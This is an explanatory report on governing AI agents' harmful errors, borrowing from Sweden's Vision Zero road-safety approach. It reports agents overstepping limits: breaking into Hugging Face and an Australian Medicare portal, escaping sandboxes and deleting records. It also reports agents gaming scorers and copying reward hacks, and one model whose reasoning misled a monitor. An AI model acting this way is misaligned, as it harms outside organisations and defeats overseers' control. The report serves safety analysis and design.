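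Confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Wang and colleagues think the agent either waited at the confirmation step or was refused something the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without, but the two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't show that confirmation helped them.

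### Warnings where the agent needs them

Agents often do harm because they fail to recognise a hazard, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether telling them about it would help. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which it had done harm in at least two of three runs. They then changed one thing at a time. In the Replit case, for example, they added a note after each tool's output saying that the tests would drop the live database.

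| Change | Runs that still ended in harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| A note naming the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |
| A note naming the hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 to 62% |

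The neutral note rules out the possibility that interruption alone made the agents more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 58% of runs when the note gave only the fact, and in 1 of 40 runs when it also gave the consequence. Some rows cover fewer replications because not every incident involved a rule or a safe method.

Agents often caused harm even after a tool's output had shown them the hazard, such as a list of files with no contents. This happened in 64 of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to another model that read the records, the agents never named the hazard before acting. When the researchers replayed harmful steps with a single warning, 19 runs improved only with an early warning and six only with one just before the step. The best time for a warning is therefore unclear, and a deployer should probably show it throughout the run.

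Road designers have a similar problem with speed signs. Aarts lists inconsistent road layouts and speeds among the causes of unsafe driving, because they give drivers mixed guidance about what is safe. A wide, straight street encourages fast driving whatever the posted limit, while a narrow one with frequent crossings slows most people down. *GNS möte nr 2 2026* (Mörk, 2026), the minutes of a Swedish road safety group, records the insurer Folksam's advice that towns adopting a general 30 km/h limit should also design their streets to support it.

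A deployer can do the same by putting "live" in the live database's name, making every tool show which system it is connected to, and making the safe test command the default. In the experiment, providing a safe method helped little when it was unmarked, so the task or the tool has to point the agent to it.

Warnings are limited because somebody has to know about the hazard beforehand. A deployer who knows that the tests wipe the live database should give the tests a separate database, because some models still did harm in more than half of their runs after being warned. Warnings are more useful where software can work out the consequence from the data, for example by counting the orders that a command would delete.

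### GuardedAct's trial repairs

Cai and colleagues compared GuardedAct, their system that simulates each repair before allowing it, with three simpler methods on 500 faults in a test application.

| Method | Application recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Successful rollbacks of failed repairs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does what it likes | 64% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
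| A fixed list of repairs, one for each type of fault | 66% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| The model chooses among five types of action | 78% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five types of action, which any deployer can do without building a simulator. This limit also improved recovery, so restricting the agent did not make it less useful here. GuardedAct's further improvement came from the simulation, the approval gate and the people who reviewed a third of the actions, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Simulating an action took about eight seconds on average. Even with these safeguards, one rollback in ten failed, which is another reason for deployers to practise theirs.

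The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, because some risky repairs caused new failures. Without the simulator, recovery fell most for memory leaks and faulty settings, by 10 to 12 points. These tests measured recovery, so they don't show how much each part reduced damage to healthy services.

The gate decides whether an action can run without a person by calculating a "rollback confidence":

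confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the action's simulated blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for that incident, and r is a score for how easily people can undo this type of action. Restarting a service has an r of 0.1, and returning to an earlier configuration has an r of 0.9. Actions with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically. A restart with half the maximum blast radius has a confidence of 0.55, so it goes to a person.

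But because B can't exceed B_max, the formula always gives a return to an earlier configuration a score of at least 0.9, so it will run automatically however much damage the simulator predicts. Dividing by B_max also makes the score relative, so an action may pass just because another candidate is far worse. The gate also needs a fixed harm limit. A scripted worst-case test with a configuration change that has an enormous blast radius would quickly reveal the problem.

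The experiment covered one application, five types of fault and a model of roughly GPT-4's ability. A newer model might do less damage unchecked, and a larger company's systems might be harder to simulate. The simulator also can't detect a wrong diagnosis, so a repair that looks harmless may still go to the wrong service.

### Indicators to watch before harm occurs

Drills show how the safeguards perform on the day of the test. Between drills, a deployer could count harmful errors, but a company with one or two a year can't tell an improvement from luck. Even Sweden's yearly number of road deaths can change by as much as 15% through chance alone, according to *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022* (Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues, 2023).

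Sweden therefore also tracks conditions that affect the number of deaths. "System indicators" describe roads and vehicles, such as the share of traffic on roads with a barrier between opposing lanes. "Use indicators" describe behaviour, such as the share of traffic within the speed limit. Planners first described a 2050 road system with almost no deaths, then worked backwards to the level each indicator must reach by 2030.

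Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* reports that 54% of traffic on Swedish state roads kept to the speed limit in 2024, up from 49% in 2020 but short of the 80% needed by 2030. On state roads with limits of 90 to 120 km/h, 85% of traffic had a barrier or other separation from oncoming vehicles, the same share as in 2020 and below the required 96%. Sweden could therefore see years in advance that it would probably miss its 2030 target.

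Some evidence suggests that such indicators predict results. Rizzi attributes much of Sweden's success in meeting its 2020 targets to lower speeds, safer cars, more driving on divided roads and greater use of seat belts. But measuring a shortfall does not correct it: according to Mörk's minutes, there were 203 deaths in 2025, still too many to be on track for the target, and the pace of work required by the indicators is hard to achieve in practice.

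The table suggests equivalents for agents.

| Swedish indicator | Possible indicator for agents |
|---|---|
| Share of traffic on divided roads | Share of changes made with a credential limited to the current task |
| Share of traffic within the speed limit | Share of calls that stay within the agent's permissions and caps |
| Share of new cars with five safety stars | Share of agents running a version that has passed the current tests |
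| Share of traffic with sober drivers | Share of approvals given by someone who has handled fewer than 20 requests that day |
| Share of car occupants wearing seat belts | Share of irreplaceable data that staff have restored in a drill within the past three months |

Hurtig and colleagues require an indicator to have a proven relationship with deaths or injuries, allow the same measurement every year, be easy to measure and stay the same over time. The suggestions for agents can meet the last three requirements. They don't yet meet the first, since nobody has established how much any of them affects harm. The figure of 20 requests is also a guess.

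Sweden's indicator for divided roads counts traffic instead of kilometres, so a barrier on a busy road raises the figure more. A deployer should likewise count actions instead of credentials, because a company with 99 narrow credentials and one broad one may be using the broad one for most of its work. Logs are also better than questionnaires. Sweden surveys towns about their safety work for pedestrians and cyclists, and Mörk notes that the answers can depend on which part of the town's administration fills in the form.

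Some indicators are ambiguous. If the number of blocked calls rises, the agent may be making more mistakes, or the limits may be too tight for a new task. If it falls to zero, the agent may have improved, or someone may have switched off the limits. The owner has to look at some of the calls to find out which, and can confirm that the limits are still on by running a script that deliberately makes calls they should block.

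### The missing field evidence

The ROGUE-AI and GuardedAct results come from simulations and test systems. Neither study compares companies that use these safeguards in ordinary work with similar companies that don't. Such a comparison could show whether staff keep the safeguards switched on, whether they give the agent wider access because they feel protected, and how many real losses the safeguards prevent.

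A field trial would be possible, but it would need a fair number of companies. Suppose each company has 1.8 harmful errors a year, as in the earlier illustration, and the safeguards halve that rate. If the errors are independent, a one-year trial would need about 26 companies with the safeguards and 26 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the errors come in clusters of five, it would need about 130 of each. Showing that caps reduce the size of losses could take many more companies, because a few very large losses may make up most of the total.

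A vendor with several hundred customers could test a new safeguard by giving it to a random half of them first. The other half would go without it for a year, which is hard to justify for basic protections such as separate backups but easier for measures whose benefits are still uncertain, such as warnings or an extra approval step.

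## Who is responsible for which safeguard

If a drill shows that a spending cap doesn't work, somebody has to fix it. The fictional shop's agent uses one company's model inside another company's harness, and pays refunds through a third company's service. After a failure, each company may have reason to blame the others. Carmakers, road authorities and drivers can also blame each other after a crash, and Sweden's parliament addressed this problem when it adopted Vision Zero.

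### Vision Zero's rule on responsibility

The decision of 1997 divides responsibility for safety as follows:

1. The designers of the road system have ultimate responsibility for its design, upkeep and use, and therefore for how safe it is.
2. Road users must follow the traffic rules and show consideration and judgement.
3. If road users fail to do so, perhaps because they lack knowledge or ability, and someone gets hurt or might get hurt, the designers must take further measures to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

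The word "designers" covers more than engineers. *The Vision Zero Handbook*, by Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues, applies it to road authorities, carmakers, taxi and haulage companies, the police, and driving schools.

Many countries that later adopted the approach kept the idea of shared responsibility but left out the designers' duty to change the design when users break the rules. Without that duty, a road authority can close its investigation of a death once it has found a driver who broke the law, and leave the road unchanged even though other drivers will break the same law.

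### Blame for an error and the duty to prevent harm

In a chapter of the handbook, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes "blame responsibility", deserving blame for something, from "task responsibility", a duty to do or achieve something. Suppose a speeding motorist runs over a child on the way to school. The motorist deserves the blame, but can't stop other people from speeding there. Only a public authority can install speed bumps or build an underpass, so the authority has the task of preventing the next death.

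One person's responsibility for causing an accident, or for preventing one, need not shrink because others are responsible too. If two speeding drivers collide at a crossroads, and either one's speed alone would have caused the crash, neither is only half to blame. When a government makes a road safer, drivers still have to drive carefully. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder and its hosting provider disagreed about whose fault it was. Whoever was right, the provider could delay deletions and the founder could remove stray tokens.

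People also tend to choose "the cause" of an accident based on whom they already expect to blame. Hansson imagines a chain saw that nobody can control at full speed. A gauge shows the legal limit, and hundreds of people die each year because users exceed it. Everyone he has put this case to blames the manufacturer. A car that can go far above any speed limit has much the same design, but people blame the driver. An agent with an administrator's password and an instruction not to use it is a lot like the chain saw.

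Swedish road designers are responsible for road safety but face no legal liability if they fail, whereas employers in most countries face sanctions for unsafe workplaces. Hansson doubts that anyone knows whether liability would make roads safer. Sweden's good record is therefore some evidence for making designers responsible for safety, but no evidence that they should also be legally liable.

### A division of duties for agents

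The table applies this reasoning to AI agents. It is a proposal and does not describe current law.

| Party | Safeguards that it is best placed to supply, or that only it can | What it must tell the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training that makes harmful errors rarer, and tests before release | Known failures, coming changes to the model, and incidents in its own testing |
| Harness maker | Permissions and approval gates that the model cannot bypass, and complete logs | Which limits the software enforces and which are only instructions to the model |
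| Tool or cloud provider | Narrow credentials, recoverable deletion, and caps at the resource itself | What each credential permits, and what else a deletion destroys |
| Deployer | The harm limit, the choice of what the agent can reach, and practised recovery | What the agent may do, and any harm it has done, including to outsiders |
| User | A clear task, and facts that nobody else knows, such as which file has no copy | Errors they notice, and approval requests they don't understand |
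| Regulator | Compulsory reporting, and limits that cover many companies at once | Warnings drawn from all the reports |

The right-hand column matters because a party can't fix a hazard it doesn't know about. For example, the developer can't tell which of the shop's databases is live, and the shop can't see that a model update has changed how the agent interprets its returns policy.

Vision Zero's duty to act again also applies to approval gates. Employees who approve requests without reading them have not done their part, but the deployer and the harness maker must still change the gate. Anthropic did roughly this when it found that its testers refused few dangerous commands and made an automated check the default.

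A company that appears in several rows has the duties of each. OpenAI was both developer and deployer when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare breach and the conflicting accounts

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, broke in, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

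Under the division above, OpenAI should have confined the agent, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, should have set up its server to refuse the agent's commands. Each is responsible for its own failure, regardless of the other's. But the two sides gave different accounts of what the agent had done.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's published account with that of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI wrote that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese called the incident a "hack" and said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not mention in its published account. Novaknown notes that the portal exists to give public data to anonymous visitors, and judged that the rhetoric went beyond the established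 facts.

OpenAI's own email to Services Australia, which reporters later obtained, mostly supports Albanese. It says the model found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created "a small test file". That goes well beyond visiting a public website. The email mentions only one created file, so it doesn't settle whether there were others. Both sides agree there is no evidence that the agent accessed any patient's records.

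### Twelve weeks without a warning

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint about the delay. The tabled emails make it possible to break the delay into parts.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody at Services Australia reading it | A day and a half |
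| From then to the prime minister's office hearing of it | About a week |

For those twelve weeks, the server presumably remained open to anyone else who found the same flaw. OpenAI knew about it for at least four of those weeks. An earlier warning would have let Services Australia fix the flaw and check whether other intruders had used it, which gets harder as old logs disappear.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had had to report the incident within three days of recording it, the warning would have come about 26 days sooner. The other 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Companies therefore also need a duty to monitor their agents, and website owners need to watch for intruders themselves.

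The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the prime minister's department (PM&C), therefore examines both how agencies pass on such warnings and what AI companies should report.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes reporting as a coming requirement. The government is also weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents, and Information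 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for "significant penalties".

OpenAI found this incident by searching its own records, but companies may search less if they expect a fine for each incident they find. American aviation regulators address this problem by waiving the penalty for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly punish late reports and missing logs more heavily than the incidents themselves. It could also require companies to report how many actions their agents took, a number that incident catalogues lack and that is needed to calculate incident rates.

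### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for one that uses a system in its work. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to the dates in the table.

| Party | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, and inform companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
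| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (the most powerful ones) | Also test and secure the model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logs and human oversight, write instructions, and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous | The same dates |

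Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Like Vision Zero, the Act gives designers most of the responsibility. But it classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, rather than by how much damage it could do. A refund agent or a coding assistant would usually fall outside that category even if it had an administrator's password. A shop using the refund agent would have few duties beyond making sure customers know they are dealing with an AI.

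The Act might not have produced an earlier warning about the Medicare breach even if the portal had been in Europe. For high-risk systems, a "serious incident" means harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the agent caused none of these. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covered an internal agent on the open internet. The reporting deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the search.

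### California's lawsuit and the SAFE AI Act

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. The state is suing under two general laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and that developing such models without the necessary safeguards endangers the public.

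California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If the state proves this, it will be a strong argument for compulsory reporting. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

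The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one per deceived customer, the total could be enormous. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and an order to change could matter more than the fines. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

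The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a federal law described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. One such third party is Services Australia, which had no contract with OpenAI and never agreed to the risk. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

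Liability for developers makes sense where the developer also runs the agent, as in the Medicare case. It is harder to justify when a deployer leaves a password that grants broad access where the agent can find it, because the developer can't see the password or remove it. A court would need a way to divide the cost between developer and deployer, or developers might refuse to serve careless customers. That might be good, but it would also shut out some small businesses that cannot prove they are careful.

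### Insurance and the price of a harm limit

Contracts leave much of the loss with the deployer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a shop that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, well below its harm limit of $5,000.

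Insurance could cover the difference and put a price on the limit:

yearly premium ≈ harmful errors per year × average insured loss + the insurer's costs and margin

At the earlier illustrative rate of 1.8 harmful errors a year, a limit of $5,000 per error keeps the expected loss to at most $9,000 a year. Without limits, at $450,000 per error, it could be $810,000. Raising the limit from $5,000 to $10,000 would add at most $9,000 to the premium, which the owner could compare with the business lost when the agent stops on a busy day.

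But an insurer doesn't know the error rate any better than the shop does. A shared fault could also bring claims from many shops at once, so the insurer has to hold more money in reserve and charge for doing so.

Hua and colleagues propose a way to settle claims without relying on the goodwill of the company that provides the agent. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as "no payment above $100", and deposits money on a blockchain, a public ledger that it cannot secretly alter. The harness logs each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log, so later changes are detectable. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a violation, doesn't match the fingerprints or never arrives, the user receives a fixed payment.

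In tests on recorded runs from three benchmarks, the checks caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8% after the researchers made some of the harnesses record more, such as the user's consent. The checks also raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs. In the customer service runs, which most closely resemble the shop, detection rose from 18% to 60%. Much of that improvement came from better records, which a harness maker could supply without insurance.

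The method can't check whether an agent followed a rule that requires interpretation. In one of the nine real incidents the paper examines, an agent published a hostile article about a programmer who had rejected its code, and no simple check can establish whether an article is defamatory. The method also can't determine what a general command did. In another incident, an agent deleted most of a user's files with a single command. The log would show whether the user had approved that command, but not which files it would delete.

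Hua and colleagues also do not specify how large the payments and deposits should be. Each provider pays from its own deposit, so nobody pools the risk as an ordinary insurer would. In their example, the deposit covers ten payments, so if a shared fault hit 200 shops, 190 would have to wait until the provider added money. Outsiders such as Services Australia could not claim, because only the registered user of a session can file.

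### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to dividing responsibility among six parties is that each may leave the work to the others. Hansson expects this with self-driving cars. If two collide, both carmakers, a road authority, the operators of communication systems and various subcontractors may dispute the blame, and the car industry has a history of long disputes of this kind.

Blame for a failure may also fall on the human operator closest to it, even if that operator had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

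A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her description well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. US crash investigators criticised the driver, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and not guarding against their inattention. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

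Hansson thinks it not unreasonable to blame a standby driver who fails to take over, but that depends on whether people can stay alert while a machine does the work. The approval experiments described earlier suggest that many can't. When an employee clicks "approve" on the sixtieth request of the day, the company gets a record of consent but very little protection against errors. The employee could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

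The best reply to both problems is that duties should go to the people who have control. Jarmak makes this point in a heading, "Assign responsibility only where control exists". A reviewer has control only if they can see the hazard, have time to consider it and can stop the action. An employee who decides on two account suspensions a day, with the customer's history on the screen, may well meet those conditions. If the employee faces sixty vague prompts a day instead, the duty belongs to whoever designed the prompts and set their number.

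A weakness of this reply is that a company can deliberately avoid control. A cloud provider might offer only tokens with full permissions, then argue that customers choose how to use them. So the test should include the control a party could reasonably have had. Vision Zero also gives the designers ultimate responsibility, so that every duty has an owner. For agents, the deployer is usually best suited to that role, because it gave the agent its access and can revoke it.

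The shop's owner can assign each safeguard to one person in advance and give that person the authority to change it and to stop the agent. No one would still be responsible for the limit across all 200 shops that use the same agent. The agent's vendor or the payments company would have to accept that duty in a contract, or a regulator would have to impose it.

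## When agents cross their limits or one error is enough

Giving every safeguard an owner helps only if the safeguard still works when an agent tries to get around it. An agent that can't finish its task may well try. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of test environments that their designers had thought were sealed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure their full ability, the company ran the models without the safeguards in its public products. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from the public internet and one another. The agents needed to install software, so their sandboxes could reach one internal service that supplied it.

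The isolation therefore depended on that shared service, which had previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents began leaving messages for one another on it, and its flaws eventually let them reach the internet. A single component had compromised both the barrier between agents and the barrier between them and the internet.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company has improved its monitors in response to this incident.

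The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The break-in led to the California lawsuit described earlier.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

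Most agents had already cheated to get their answers, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores. The counts are approximate because METR had to use other AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records.

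Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over harming a real company, then went ahead after a peer posted "GO". It had treated that message as permission, which is another reason to keep approval gates where agents can't write to them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, but the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic and the partner both believed this. The instructions also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

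| Model | What else was wrong with the test | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise had no intended solution within its limits | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
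| Internal research model | The model could not reach the fictional target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody stopped any of them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the January Opus 4.6 case only in August, because its first search had missed it.

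A simple test before each run could have prevented these incidents. A script inside the test environment would try to contact an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.) By September, it had changed its mind. The models had often written that their surroundings were simulated, and the company had believed them. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

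A second model provides weak redundancy if the first model's reasoning can mislead it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But they did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

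### Open networks and impossible tasks

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 published incidents in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside their approved limits. In 19 of them, Bouke found that an environment meant to be isolated had open network access. That would make most of these incidents failures of ordinary containment, which companies know how to fix.

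The category is rather broad, though. It includes the Hugging Face case, where the environment was closed until agents got through it, and a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model in that test had internet access on purpose. Only one of the 22 incidents, the Replit deletion, happened in ordinary deployment. The reports rarely mention attempts that a boundary blocked, so the review can't show how often isolation works.

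Bouke's model of such incidents explains why impossible tasks are so dangerous. At each attempt, an agent may finish the task properly (with probability s), give up or ask for help (g), get stopped from outside (d), or cross its limits (e). Otherwise it tries again. If these chances stay constant and the agent may go on indefinitely, then:

share of runs that end outside the limits = e / (s + g + d + e), where e = a × b

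Here a is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden, and b is the chance that the boundary lets it through. Suppose the agent tries something forbidden in one attempt out of 100, and the boundary lets one in ten of those through, so e is 0.1%. The agent finishes the job in 5% of attempts and gives up in 0.1%, and nobody is monitoring it. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

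| Situation | Runs that end outside the limits |
|---|---|
| The task is possible | 2% |
| The task is impossible | 50% |
| Impossible, with a boundary that fails a tenth as often | 9% |
| Impossible, with an agent that gives up in 2% of attempts | 5% |

The probabilities are invented, and a real agent probably learns from blocked attempts, which would make things worse. But OpenAI's figures follow a similar pattern. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

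A deployer can reduce the danger by making it easy for an agent to stop. In an experiment that Bouke cites, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of programming tasks with contradictory tests, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person to look at. The mechanism for stopping also has to work. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times. A rehearsal should include an impossible task to test whether the agent can report it and stop.

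### Cheating that spreads between agents

Wang and colleagues used ROGUE-AI to recreate the first step of the Hugging Face incident, when agents started to coordinate. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Half of them could not finish because their decryption keys had supposedly gone to other agents. A configuration file mentioned a shared message board. All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 posted requests on it, the first after 62 seconds. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted.

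In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so its higher rate can't be compared with the first run's. The agents with keys never opened the board, so none of them shared a key. The replication shows how readily agents start to coordinate, but it doesn't test whether they would go on to attack anyone. Wang and colleagues advise designers to keep shared services out of sandboxes.

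Agents can also start cheating after they see other agents do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent was given a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and was told not to write code just to pass that test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

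Catching the cheat did surprisingly little to stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The earlier estimates of harmful errors per year mostly assumed that errors are independent, and these results show how wrong that assumption can be. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time on their own, about one will cheat on average. There is a 69% chance that at least one cheats, and if its work passes and the others see it, about 15 of the 16 may end up cheating. A limit for each agent would then be far too loose, for the same reason as when 200 shops share one fault.

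Cheating does not always spread, and warnings from honest agents greatly reduced it. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. On a second problem in the large networks, no agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the experiments don't show how fast cheating spreads in ordinary work. Even so, a deployer has good reason to remove rejected work from shared records, because agents can still see the method if the work is only labeled "rejected".

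### Ordinary security against more capable models

The sandboxes, narrow credentials and network rules described earlier come from ordinary computer security and rest on the assumption that getting past them takes rare skill and a lot of time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested that assumption on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had passed a security design review, and its builders had not planted any way in.

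GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault halted the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

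The test was easier in some ways than attacking a real company would be. No security team was watching, the model's own safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result therefore does not show that the public version can break into any firm. But Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the Institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", so even the experts who built it misjudged how long it would last.

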